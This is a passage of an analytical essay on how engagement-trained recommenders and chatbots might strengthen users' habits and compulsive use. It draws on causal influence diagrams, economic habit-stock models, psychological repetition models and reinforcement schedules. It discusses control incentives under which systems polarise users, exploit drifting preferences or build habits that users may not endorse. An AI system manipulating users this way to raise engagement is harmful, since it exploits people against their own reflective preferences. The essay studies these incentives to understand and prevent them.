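# Habit formation and compulsive use as latent variables in models of engagement-optimizing AI

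## Engagement-trained systems and the missing habit variable

Companies that run recommender systems and chatbots often use engagement to train them or to choose between versions of them. Engagement is measured use, such as clicks, minutes, messages or return visits. AI safety researchers have asked for some years what this training encourages besides good recommendations and useful answers. Their models usually describe the user by opinions or preferences, which the system can learn and perhaps change, and rarely include habits. Yet habits grow with repetition, fade when the repetition stops, and raise use whether or not the person would choose that use on reflection. Habit and compulsion are latent variables, which means researchers can't observe them directly and have to infer them from their effects.

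A person might plug in a phone beside the bed at eleven each night and then open a video feed without ever deciding to watch videos. The log of one evening contains a session start, a list of videos and forty minutes of watch time, and the logs of other evenings look much the same. If "preference" is the only user variable in a model, the model can fit this record only with a strong preference for late-night video. If the person opened a chatbot in bed every night instead, the message counts would likewise lead to an inferred preference for late-night chatbot use.

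*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) compares the error to that of a well-meaning host who sees a guest eating chips, wrongly concludes that the guest wants more, and puts more out. The paper argues that the problem arises even when a platform's operators are only trying to make users happy, if they infer what users want from their behaviour.

A click record doesn't show why someone clicked. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos. The recommender has identical data on both, but an article on federal politics will probably do better with Alice. A third student who clicked on all three because she opens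 the app on every bus ride would leave the same record, but her clicks would drop off if she started cycling instead.

### How engagement becomes the objective

Reinforcement learning is the most direct way to train a system for engagement. The system tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. In the formulation that Kasirzadeh and Evans draw from the recommender literature, the state summarises the user's recent clicks, the action is an item or a bundle of items, and the reward comes from clicks or likes. A discount factor, β, sets how much a click next week counts relative to a click now. Simpler recommenders count only the immediate response. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), Pinterest's engineers also include in each recommendation's reward a discounted sum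 of the user's later actions in the session, as a stand-in for long-term value.

Chatbot developers more often train on approval. People rate or compare replies, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the chatbot to produce replies that this model scores highly. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that, without further constraints, such training favours whatever wins approval, including manipulation. Approval differs from use, since a reply can please a rater who never returns. The two are more closely related when the raters are the product's own customers, judging replies mid-conversation.

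Engagement can also shape a system through the choice between versions of a product. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions and compares the results. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes a test at Spotify in which a new podcast recommender raised listening time attributable to recommendations by 81 per cent for affected users over 60 days, which is long enough for routines to form. A company that keeps whichever version wins such a test could select for habit-building even if no version was trained to optimize anything beyond the next click. Carroll and colleagues raise a similar worry that retraining and tuning may push systems with short-term objectives towards long-term strategies.

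Engagement numbers alone are not enough to determine why one version of a system outperformed another. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) distinguishes changes in who uses a system, such as moderate readers leaving because of inflammatory content, from changes in how a given user responds. A stronger habit is a change of the second kind, though the paper's example of that kind is a person who finds a fake story more believable when they have seen it before.

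How much this matters for habit depends on the planning horizon, which is how far into the future the objective counts engagement. Carroll and colleagues observe that no recommender can get a person addicted in one step. But one that optimises over many steps could shift a person gradually. They also note the irony that platforms became interested in long-term metrics partly to get rid of clickbait.

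### Influence diagrams and the control incentive

Researchers draw causal influence diagrams, or influence diagrams for short, to work out what a training set-up rewards without the details of the algorithm. These graphs have decision nodes for the system's choices, utility nodes for its objective (the quantity that training raises), and other nodes for whatever else matters in the environment, including things that nobody can measure. Arrows into a decision node show what information is available when the system chooses. All other arrows show that one variable has a causal effect on another. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists reward tampering, political polarisation by recommenders, honesty and manipulation among the problems that researchers have modelled this way.

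*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example for recommenders. A system picks posts to maximise a user's clicks, using a model of the user's initial opinions. Posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. The designers want the system to pick posts that suit the user, but not to make the user's clicks more predictable by showing them polarising material.

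A system has a control incentive (short for instrumental control incentive) on a variable if influencing that variable is a means by which the system raises its objective. The formal definition rests on a counterfactual. Let U be the objective, X the variable in question, and X_d the value that X would have taken under some alternative decision d. There is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some d gives

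E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U],

where the actual decision still follows the optimal policy and both expectations take as given what the system observes. In words: if the system could choose its effect on X separately from all its other effects, would the choice make any difference to its score?

Suppose a political post stirs up the user, who then clicks on it with probability 0.7 but would click with probability 0.5 if calm. An apolitical post leaves the user calm and gets a click with probability 0.6. The best policy is therefore to show the political post. If the user saw that post but stayed in the mood the apolitical post would have produced, the click probability would fall from 0.7 to 0.5. Because the two probabilities differ, there is a control incentive on the user's opinion. Here the effect on opinion also determines which post is shown, since without it the apolitical post would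 be the better choice.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits a control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to the objective that passes through X. "Admits" means that some set of numbers compatible with the graph would produce the incentive. A path therefore shows only that the incentive is possible, while the absence of one rules it out. In the posts example, the path runs from posts through influenced opinion to clicks. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, and a system able to set them would benefit, but no path leads to them from the decision, so the diagram admits no control incentive on them.

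The path test also applies to systems that act repeatedly if researchers fix the policy for later steps and treat the present action as the single decision. *MONA* (2025) uses the test this way to show that an ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive over every later state that affects its rewards, while the paper's proposed training method limits the incentive to the current step.

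There is also some evidence that a learning algorithm will follow such a path when it finds one. In a small simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a standard algorithm consistently learned to polarise simulated users early on, because polarised users then responded more reliably to matching content. A real system may still fail to act on an incentive because it lacks data, training or capacity, and the graph does not show how strong the incentive is. Carroll and colleagues raise the more awkward difficulty that it is often unclear which nodes a diagram should have. This is the main difficulty for habit, because the test can only flag a variable that somebody has included in the diagram.

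### Habit, wanting, temptation and compulsive use

Several different things could keep the bedtime viewer watching, and everyday talk of "addictive" apps runs them together.

Habit strength is how readily a familiar cue triggers a behaviour without deliberation. A phone charger, for example, might be a viewer's cue to watch videos. If the viewer moves it to the kitchen and stops watching, without feeling they have given anything up, the watching was mostly habit. Economists use a related variable, the habit stock, which is a decaying sum of past use that raises present use. Computer scientists tend to model habit as a way of choosing. *Balancing Benefits and Risks* (Bolis, Livella and colleagues, 2025) simulates users who blend a habitual component, which repeats whatever has paid off before, with a planning component, which works out consequences from an internal model of the world. These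 users faced a recommender that adapted to them, and the more weight they put on planning, the fewer of them ended up "addicted". But that label covers any simulated user who fails to follow the optimal policy, which would include one who had merely made a mistake.

Wanting is the drive to seek an experience, and liking is the pleasure it gives. One can occur without the other. For example, a viewer might want to check the feed all through dinner and then find the videos dull.

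Temptation is the extra pull of use in the moment, beyond what the person would have chosen in advance. A viewer who at noon would choose to watch for ten minutes that night may choose forty at eleven, despite remembering the earlier preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* models such a person as two selves, one impulsive and one with long-run aims, and treats the long-run self's preferences as the real ones, which is open to dispute. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) applies the same division to someone who puts on calm music for work. The long-run self decides whether to start, the impulsive self determines how long autoplay runs, and the platform earns more from longer sessions. Temptation doesn't depend on past use, so it can occur on the first evening with a new app, before any habit exists.

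Compulsive use is use that continues even though the person has tried or resolved to stop, or even though it harms them. A viewer who deletes an app on Sunday to sleep better and reinstalls it on Tuesday shows signs of compulsive use. Someone who checks the weather every morning without thinking has a habit but not a compulsion.

This last distinction is easy to miss in data. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, describe short-video addiction as compulsive and hard to control. They use viewing logs to estimate whether watching earlier in a session strengthens the link between watching now and a preference score built from predicted clicks and completion rates. It does in both of their datasets, and they interpret this as addictive behaviour. But viewing logs don't record failed resolutions to watch less,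 so their coefficient is closer to a habit stock that builds up over minutes than to compulsion in the sense above.

### A diagram with habit in it

Write x for use, s for the habit stock, and t for the period, say one evening. The base diagram has these arrows:

```
action(t), habit s(t), stable taste      →  use x(t)
use x(t), cue(t), habit s(t)             →  habit s(t+1)
use x(t), in every period counted        →  objective
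use x(t), stable taste                   →  satisfaction of stated preferences
```

The system's action, such as a recommendation or a reply, affects tonight's use. Tonight's use strengthens the habit when the cue is present, and some of the old habit carries over to tomorrow, when the habit raises use again. Stable taste also raises use every evening, so habit and taste are hard for an outside observer to tell apart. A habit acts only when its cue is present, and the diagram includes this condition in the arrow from habit to use. If the system sends notifications, it supplies cues itself, so the diagram needs another arrow, from action to cue.

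Stated preferences are what people say they want from a system, or choose in advance, when they are not using it. Use can raise or lower how well these preferences are satisfied, but their satisfaction does not directly affect the objective.

The path test gives different results for the user's habit and taste. Tonight's action affects tonight's use, which affects tomorrow's habit and, through it, tomorrow's use. This path reaches the objective, and the diagram admits a control incentive on habit, only if the objective counts tomorrow's use. Taste has no arrow from the system. This is a simplification, since Kasirzadeh and Evans let recommendations change a user's interests, but it keeps the effect of habit separate from the effect of changed opinions.

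Satisfaction of stated preferences is not on any path to the objective, so any change in it is a side effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of such a side effect. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He knows this will happen, but he gains nothing from it and it is not one of his reasons for setting the fire.

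Habit is a hidden node, which influence diagrams can represent. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) diagram a system that recommends a daily calorie intake. The right recommendation depends on physical activity, which the system cannot measure, so it uses a step count instead. Minutes of use relate to habit in roughly the way steps relate to activity, but the engagement-trained system's objective is also the sum of those minutes.

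### How far published diagrams go

Most published diagrams of recommenders represent the user only as opinions or as an undivided user state. Kasirzadeh and Evans add a hidden variable for interests that clicks do not reveal, and say they use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. Carroll and colleagues draw a general "user state" that posts affect and that affects later reward. Either variable could include habit, but a single variable for everything about the user cannot show that a system strengthens someone's habits while leaving their opinions unchanged.

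The framework in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* gives a more specific reason to treat habit separately. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) split the state into a robust part and a "delicate" part, where goals are hard to specify and deliberate harm is easy. They propose training that removes the incentive to control the delicate part. For the result to be safe, the delicate part must also be stable, meaning that influence not aimed at it seldom does damage. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable. Habits seem less stable, because ordinary repetition strengthens them whether or not training rewards this.

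Ward and colleagues do mention addiction by name, as a property of content. Their recommender can show comedy, drama or something "addictive", and the user watches if the item matches their preference or is addictive. The recommender scores 1 if the user watches, so matching the preference and showing addictive content are equally good policies. Nothing carries over to a later viewing, so the diagram cannot represent what addictive content does to a person over time. Their chatbot diagram has a similar limitation because it covers only one exchange, with a prompt, a message, a human response and a score.

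Other graphs have memory of a different kind. In *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022), a user's interaction history affects both what the system shows and how the user rates it. In the paper's example, a viewer tires of action films after seeing too many, so past use lowers later response, whereas habit would raise it. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends exercise suggestions up to twelve times a week. Its graph has two slow, partly hidden states: how the participant feels about being active and how useful the suggestions seem. An ill-timed suggestion can lower perceived usefulness one week and enjoyment of exercise the next. The published graph, which is simplified, has no habit node, even though the aim is lasting behaviour change. The paper does show that engineers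 can build a working system around slow user states that they observe only in part. The system's objective is the participant's reported feeling about exercise, and app use is only a means to it.

The Spotify work comes closest to a published habit node. Maystre and colleagues hypothesize that recommendations matter in the long run because they help people form listening habits with particular shows. Their graph runs from recommendation to immediate listening, then to a "content-relationship state", and then to future engagement with the show. In the versions they built, the state is a decaying record of the days on which the person listened. It is separate from a slowly changing vector for the person's tastes and from context such as the time of day. To score a show, the system multiplies how much recommending it raises the chance of a listen today by how much a listen today adds to the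 expected number of listening days, including today. The system therefore values a recommendation partly by the routine it is likely to start. Spotify now uses the method for hundreds of millions of listeners.

The base diagram extends this one in a few ways. Spotify's state is a sum over logged listening, so it is fully observed. It would be just as high for a devoted fan who deliberately chooses the show every morning as for someone who no longer notices putting it on. It tracks attachment to a single show and includes neither a cue nor a general habit of opening the app. The graph also has no separate variable for what listeners say they want. Maystre and colleagues write about long-term satisfaction but measure it by the reward, which in their implementation counts days of listening. A person who keeps returning to a show but wishes they did not would therefore raise the measure as much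 as a contented listener.

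## How habit strength grows and fades

In the base diagram, tomorrow's habit depends on tonight's use, cue and habit, but there is no formula for combining them. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have each proposed formulas. In most of these, habit grows with use, and the formulas are hard to tell apart over a few weeks of steady use. Their predictions are quite different for a user who goes on holiday, moves house or stops enjoying the product.

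### The habit stock

Economists usually start from a 1988 model of addiction by Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, in which consuming something today raises demand for it tomorrow. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, apply a version of it to the time Americans spend on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. Their rule for the habit stock is

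s(t+1) = ρ(s(t) + x(t)).

This period's use joins the stock, and a share ρ of the total carries over. A period lasts three weeks, and x is in minutes per day. The stock raises use in turn:

x(t) = b + λs(t).

Here b stands for everything else that affects use, such as taste, price and temptation. The straight line comes from assuming that each extra minute is a little less enjoyable than the one before, and that every minute is more enjoyable for someone with a larger stock.

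Allcott and colleagues estimate ρ at 0.299 and λ at 1.15, using an experiment that paid people to cut their use for three weeks. Suppose a run of unusually good recommendations adds 10 minutes a day to someone's use for one period. In the next period, the stock is 0.299 × 10 = 2.99 higher, so use is 1.15 × 2.99 = 3.4 minutes higher. In the period after that, 0.89 of the 2.99 remains and the extra 3.4 minutes add 1.03, so the stock is 1.92 higher and use is 2.2 minutes higher. Use is then 1.4 minutes higher in the following period. After the 3.4-minute increase, each increase is ρ(1 + λ) = 0.64 times the one before.

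All the after-effects together come to 9.6 minutes, which makes 19.6 with the original 10. In general, one minute of extra use leads to a total of

1 + λρ / (1 − ρ(1 + λ)) ≈ 1.96 minutes.

The paper gives a lower figure for the second period after a push, 0.10 minutes per minute of the push. This is λρ², which counts only what remains of the original push and omits the use that the push caused in between. The paper's own equation for the later effects includes both parts and gives 0.22.

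The same multiplier applies to a lasting change. If b rises by 10 minutes and stays there, use climbs over several periods and settles 19.6 minutes higher. Allcott and colleagues make this calculation for temptation and find that removing it would cut use by 47.5 minutes a day, or 31 per cent of the average, compared with 24.3 minutes if there were no habit.

The formula only works if ρ(1 + λ) is below 1. Above that, each after-effect is larger than the last and use grows without limit. At the estimated ρ, λ would have to reach 2.34 to cross this threshold, but the multiplier becomes sensitive to λ well below that value. If λ were 1.5 instead of 1.15, the multiplier would be about 2.8, so a modest error in λ can badly distort a long-run forecast.

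The rule also implies that habits fade at two speeds. If someone stops using the apps altogether, the stock halves in about 12 days. If they carry on as usual after something temporarily raises their use, the extra use takes about 33 days to halve, because it keeps rebuilding part of the stock.

In Becker and Murphy's version, people foresee these effects and plan around them. They would cut back before a price rise, for example, to make the later cut easier. Participants in the phone experiment predicted quite accurately that their use would stay lower after the payments ended, but they cut back in advance by only 12 per cent of what full foresight would imply. A model in which use depends only on the current habit stock therefore loses little accuracy.

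One of the experiment's results fits the rule badly. Some participants received a tool for setting daily limits on their apps, which cut their use by about 24 minutes a day in the first period. As their habit stocks ran down, the reduction should have grown to about 33, 38 and then 41 minutes over the next three periods. Instead, it shrank to 19 minutes by the final week. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost the motivation to keep to their limits, or that habit may respond differently to limits than to prices. The multiplier of 1.96 is based on the response to payments, so it may not apply to other ways of changing use.

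### Strength attached to a cue

Psychologists treat a habit as specific to one pairing of cue and action. More than a century ago, Edward Thorndike proposed the law of effect, under which rewarded actions become more likely. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) describes another of his proposals, the less famous law of exercise, under which people tend to repeat past actions whether or not they were rewarded.

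Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, turn the law of exercise into a model. Write h for the strength of the habit of taking one action at one cue. Each time the cue occurs,

new h = h + α(A − h),

where A is 1 if the person takes the action and 0 if they do something else, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Each repetition closes a fixed share of the gap between the habit's present strength and its maximum. Reward does not appear in the equation.

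Reward still matters indirectly, because people choose to repeat what they like. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues combine the rule with a goal-directed system that does weigh rewards. The habit learns from every action, including the ones the goal-directed system chose. Someone who deliberately opens a news app at breakfast because it is good will form a habit of doing so. A worse app would build the same habit if something such as a work requirement made the person open it as often.

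The best-known measurements of habit growth come from Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2009), in *How are habits formed*. They asked 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students, to pick something healthy to do once a day at a fixed cue, such as eating fruit with lunch or running before dinner. For 84 days the volunteers rated how automatic the behaviour felt, on a scale from 0 to 42. The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's ratings:

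y = P − G·e^(−ct),

where P is the plateau, G is the gap between the plateau and the starting level, t is the day and c is the speed of growth.

The curve fitted well for only 39 of the 82 people who provided enough data. Among these 39, the median c was 0.042 per day, and the median time to reach 95 per cent of the plateau was 66 days. The times ranged from 18 to 254 days, though the upper end is an extrapolation because the study lasted only 84 days. Many of the people whose ratings did not follow the curve had performed the behaviour less consistently.

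*A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* points out that the repetition rule produces this curve for anyone who performs the action every day. A c of 0.042 corresponds to an α of about 0.041. A person with typical values starts at 5 and levels off at 35, gaining about 1.2 points from the first repetition and about 0.4 from the thirtieth.

But the habit-stock rule produces the same curve. If use is constant, the stock approaches a ceiling, and the remaining distance shrinks by the factor ρ each period. The phone estimate of ρ, 0.299 per three weeks, means that about 5.6 per cent of the remaining distance closes each day, against 4.1 per cent for Lally's typical volunteer. The phone rate falls within the middle half of the well-fitted group. The comparison is loose, because one figure comes from minutes on a phone and the other from ratings of how automatic it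 feels to eat fruit. Still, we can't tell from growth curves alone which rule is right.

When a volunteer skipped a day after three successes in a row, the automaticity score fell by 0.29 points on average, and it recovered once they resumed. Under the repetition rule, someone with a score of 25 who did something else at the cue would lose about a point. The smaller observed drop may mean that doing nothing weakens a habit less than performing a rival action does, or that habits fade more slowly than they grow. Longer gaps seem to matter more. Lally and colleagues cite an earlier exercise study in which people who missed a whole week were less likely to keep going.

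Experiments provide reasonable support for the claim that repetition is enough to strengthen a habit. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often participants made a response independently of how much it was rewarded. Responses made more often in training showed stronger habits at test, and these habits were largely unrelated to value-based measures of habit. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) likewise found that a model in which habits strengthen through repetition alone accounted for how people learned sequences of actions.

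In studies of daily life, reward may play a larger role. In *Effects of behavioral performance, intrinsic reward value, and context stability*, participants tried to make a habit of filling half their dinner plate with vegetables. Average habit strength was most closely associated with how stable the setting was, followed by how often participants performed the behavior. Reward had a separate but significantly smaller association. None of the three predicted how a person's habit would change from one day to the next.

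*Habits, Quick and Easy* found a stronger association between habit strength and reward, especially for behaviours that people considered complex. However, one of its analyses measured habit as frequency multiplied by the stability of the setting. People do rewarding things more often, so this measure would be associated with reward even if habits grew through repetition alone. Habit strength probably depends mostly on repetition in a stable setting, with some direct contribution from reward when the behaviour is complicated. Reward may therefore matter more for working through a tax return with a chatbot than for opening a feed, which is a very simple behaviour.

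### Planning and cached values

A rival tradition treats habit as a memory of reward. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, propose that the brain has two controllers that both seek reward. A planning controller predicts the outcome of each action and estimates what that outcome is worth now. A caching controller stores a single estimate, for each action in each situation, of how much reward usually follows. At bedtime, the planning controller would predict which videos the feed is likely to show and estimate whether they are worth staying up for, while the caching controller would use only its stored estimate for opening the feed in bed.

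The evidence comes mainly from rats trained to press a lever for food. Experimenters made the food unattractive, either by feeding the rats beforehand or by pairing the food with illness, and then let the rats press the lever without delivering any food. Rats with moderate training pressed much less, while rats with extensive training kept pressing. A cached value contains no information about which food the lever brings, so it can't change until the rat presses the lever and experiences the poorer result.

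In the model, each controller estimates an action's value and its own uncertainty about that value, and the brain relies on the less uncertain estimate. Planning makes better use of limited experience, so it dominates early on. But each step of planning introduces some computational error, while looking up a cached value does not. With enough practice, caching becomes more reliable for actions that are several steps from the reward.

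This explains why well-trained rats still responded to the change in the food's value in their final action, going to the tray. They also remained sensitive to it when there were two actions with different rewards, which divided the same amount of experience between the actions. If the account carries over to phones, picking up the phone should become automatic before choosing a video does. The simulated users of Bolis and colleagues belong to this tradition, combining planning with a tendency to repeat rewarded actions.

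Miller and colleagues object that caching is the wrong model of habit. Habitual and goal-directed behaviour depend on clearly separable brain circuits, but the circuits that researchers have linked to planning and caching largely overlap. They therefore assign both planning and caching to goal-directed behaviour and attribute habit to repetition.

The disagreement matters when a product gets worse and people keep using it. Each disappointing visit lowers a cached value but strengthens a repetition-based habit. In a simulation by Miller and colleagues, action A yields a reward half the time and action B never does, until the two swap after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon learns that B is better, but the habit continues to favour A until the simulated agent has been choosing B consistently for some time.

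Evidence from people is weaker than evidence from rats, partly because habits are extremely hard to produce in a laboratory, as Nebe and colleagues note. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) argue against treating behaviour as either completely goal-directed or completely unaffected by goals, and call for tests of how habits and goals combine. This favours modelling a user with a habit variable and a goal-directed variable that both affect use.

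### Preferences that move with recommendations

Recommender researchers have mostly written update rules for preferences. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, take three effects from psychology and give each a formula. An item is a list of numbers v, which might record how much sport or comedy it contains, and the user's tastes are a matching list p. The user's rating of an item is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, plus some noise. After each recommendation, p changes in one of these ways:

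```
mere exposure:        new p = p + α(v − p)
operant conditioning: new p = p + α|z|(sign(z)·v − p)
hedonic adaptation:   new p = p + α(p₀ − p)
```

Under mere exposure, people come to like whatever they encounter often. Under operant conditioning, their tastes move towards items that turn out better than expected and away from items that turn out worse. The variable z measures this surprise. Under hedonic adaptation, tastes drift back to a personal baseline p₀ regardless of what the system shows.

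The mere-exposure formula has the same form as the repetition rule for habit, but a different thing grows stronger in each. Mere exposure to cooking videos creates a taste for them that would persist if the user changed phones and moved house. Repetition at a cue creates a tendency to open the app at that cue, whatever the app shows.

The psychological studies behind these rules mostly measured liking. In one that Curmei and colleagues describe, each extra exposure to a product's shape raised its attractiveness by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, or by only 0.03 if the picture drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. In another, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into the song. These results support modeling liking as something that changes, but they provide little evidence about whether people came back.

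Curmei and colleagues simulated users who follow each rule, with several kinds of recommender. When the recommender always picked the item with the highest predicted rating, it kept repeating a single item, and mere-exposure users' tastes came to match it. When it picked at random, their tastes stayed near neutral. With recommenders between these two extremes, their tastes wandered from one kind of content to another.

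One recommender exploited this wandering by showing only items in the direction the user's tastes had just moved. It achieved more engagement and more variety than a standard method that gives the best possible trade-off between the two when tastes are fixed. It did so by changing the users, which neither metric could show.

Operant conditioning produced a cycle of enthusiasm and boredom. When an item pleases the user, the user's taste for it grows, so the next rating is higher and the recommender shows it again. Eventually the user's expectations catch up, and a small random dip then counts as a disappointment. This weakens the taste and lowers the next rating while expectations are still high, so the user is disappointed again. The decline continues until the user has almost no preferences left, and after a while a new enthusiasm starts.

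Curmei and colleagues know of no such oscillation in psychology. They suggest that the formula may be wrong, or that adaptive recommendation is a kind of stimulus psychologists haven't studied. They did not test any of the rules on data from a working recommender.

The printed formula for surprise also has its subtraction backwards. It takes the arctangent of the average past rating minus the current rating, which is negative when an item is better than expected. Under the update rule, a pleasant surprise would then make the user like the item less, the opposite of what the text describes. The explanation of the cycle makes sense only with the subtraction reversed. The paper also gives the arctangent's range as −1 to 1, when it is about −1.57 to 1.57. The proof that preferences stay bounded relies on the narrower range, though it still works for operant conditioning alone if α is no more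 than about 0.64. The published simulations use 0.1, so this error probably did not affect them.

### Breaks, new settings and lost rewards

The rules are easiest to compare when something interrupts a routine.

| Rule | After a break | In a new setting | When the reward disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit stock | Falls by 70 per cent per three weeks without use | No change | Use drops at once, then further as the stock shrinks |
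| Repetition at a cue | Falls only if the cue occurs and the person does something else | The old habit remains but has no cue | The habit keeps growing for as long as the person keeps acting |
| Cached value | No change until the next use | No stored value, so planning takes over | No change at first, then a fall with each poor experience |
| Mere exposure | No change | No change | Tastes still move towards whatever the system shows |
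| Operant conditioning | No change | No change | Tastes move away from the disappointing content |
| Hedonic adaptation | Tastes return to baseline over time | Tastes return to baseline over time | Tastes return to baseline over time |

If the bedtime viewer from the previous section spends three weeks at a campsite without a phone, most of the habit is gone on return under the habit-stock rule. Under the repetition rule it may be almost intact, because the viewer was away from the charger beside the bed and so never responded to it with a different action. If the viewer had stayed at home and read a book at eleven each night, the habit would have faded under both rules.

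Psychologists draw a similar distinction in their advice on breaking habits. In theory, responding to the same cue with a different behaviour changes the habit itself, while avoiding the cue or using willpower to block the behaviour leaves the habit in place.

The evidence so far doesn't confirm this. Edgren, Baretta and Inauen (2024), in *The temporal trajectories of habit decay in daily life*, followed 194 people for 91 days as they tried to break a habit of sitting, snacking, drinking or smoking. Habit strength typically fell quickly and then levelled off, as both the stock rule and the repetition rule predict. It took between 1 and 65 days to stabilise, and the differences between people were large.

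The same researchers then ran a randomised trial with 313 people who wanted to snack less, described in *Habit degradation strategies promote faster early reductions in unhealthy snacking habit strength* (Edgren, Baretta and Inauen, 2026). They assigned some to replace the snack with something else, some to resist it and some to keep snacks out of reach, and gave rewards to half of these participants. They told a control group not to try to break the habit. Habit strength fell in every group. It fell faster in the first week for people with a strategy, but the researchers found no difference in how far it fell overall between strategies, or between people with and without rewards.

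This is some evidence against a sharp distinction between replacing an action and stopping it, but it isn't strong. Many participants did not follow their instructions closely. Only people with above-midpoint habit scores could join, so some of the decline may be unusually high scores returning to normal. People who have stopped snacking may also rate the habit as weaker even if it hasn't weakened.

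A change of setting is a more promising test because the habit-stock rule has no variable for setting. Edgren and colleagues cite a study of employees whose office moved. Over four weeks, their old commuting habit gradually weakened while a new one grew. A single stock of "commuting" would have missed this because the employees still commuted every day. Two cue-specific habits describe it well if leaving home in the morning was still the cue and people now responded to it differently.

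Suppose an update makes a chatbot's replies noticeably worse, which lowers b by 10 minutes a day. Under the habit-stock rule, use falls by 10 minutes immediately and eventually by 19.6. A caching user would react only after receiving some bad replies, and a user with a strong repetition habit might continue for weeks. Any of these users would react sooner if they stopped to plan. The experiments with overtrained rats count against an immediate drop for highly practised behaviour. But they don't distinguish caching from repetition, because the experimenters withheld the food during the test so that the rats couldn't learn its new value.

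### One node or several

A single habit node is enough if one number captures every effect of past use on future use. Two users with the same number would then respond alike in any situation the model covers, even if their past use differed.

Two people who each spend 40 minutes a day on an app have the same habit stock, even if one always watches for 40 minutes in bed and the other checks for five minutes at eight different moments. The stock may be enough to predict how much extra use a better recommender will generate over the next few months, if daily life stays much the same. But if both people start charging their phones in the kitchen, a prediction based on the stock would be the same for both and probably wrong for at least one of them. The model needs a separate strength for each important cue to handle changes like this, and also when the system sends notifications.

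A model needs a separate node for wanting when wanting can change without repetition. *The Addict in Us all* distinguishes habits from incentive-salience desires, which correspond to wanting here, and argues that each can influence behaviour without the other, although they often occur together. Someone who hears that an old friend has posted wedding photos may badly want to open an app they haven't used for months. Someone else may open it out of habit, wonder why, and close it again. A model with a three-week period can average over such episodes, but a model of a system that chooses what to show from minute to minute can't, because a well-timed message may increase wanting long before a habit has had enough repetition to form.

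A diagram needs a node for the user's expectations when the quality of what the user gets varies. In the caching model and the operant-conditioning rule, the same video can strengthen or weaken later use depending on what the user expected, whereas a habit stock responds only to the minutes watched. An arrow would run from past content to the expectation node, which would affect how the user responds to the next item. A recommender that mixes weak items with strong ones changes what the user expects as well as how long they watch, and a diagram with only a habit node cannot represent the change in expectations.

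## How unpredictable rewards make use persistent

When a feed mixes strong items with weak ones, the user can't tell which kind will come next. Psychologists have studied animals in a similar position since the 1940s. Animals rewarded only some of the time usually kept responding longer after the rewards stopped than animals rewarded every time. Neither a habit stock nor a running average of past rewards explains this well.

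### Four kinds of schedule

A reinforcement schedule is a rule for which actions earn a reward. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) credits Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner's 1957 book *Schedules of Reinforcement* with formalising the study of these schedules. Rewards depend on the number of actions in a ratio schedule and on elapsed time in an interval schedule, and either kind can be fixed or variable.

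| Schedule | What earns a reward | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Every tenth action, say | A card that gives a free coffee after ten purchases |
| Variable ratio | An unpredictable number of actions | A slot machine |
| Fixed interval | The first action after a set time | Opening an app that releases one puzzle a day |
| Variable interval | The first action after an unpredictable time | Checking whether a friend has replied |

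Variable-ratio and variable-interval schedules are both variable-reward schedules, in which an action is rewarded only sometimes and at moments the person can't predict. Acting faster brings more rewards on a ratio schedule but few extra ones on an interval schedule, where rewards become available only as time passes. Baum (2025), in *Explaining Performance on Interval and Ratio Schedules with a Molar View*, notes that the two produce different rates of activity, and that ratio schedules fail to keep animals working when food is too scarce. A feed that ran on a ratio schedule therefore could not make its rewards indefinitely sparse and still keep people using it.

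In experiments on persistence, animals first earn rewards for a response, either every time or only sometimes. The experimenters then stop the rewards and measure how long the animals keep responding. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* summarises the usual result: a behaviour rewarded every time is learned quickly but also disappears quickly, while variable-ratio reward makes it much more durable. Psychologists call this difference the partial reinforcement extinction effect. According to *Avian Emotions*, it occurs in many species and under many conditions.

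### The prediction-error rule gets the order wrong

The most common formula for learning from reward is the prediction-error rule. Write V for the value that someone expects from an action and r for the reward they actually get. After each try,

new V = V + α(r − V),

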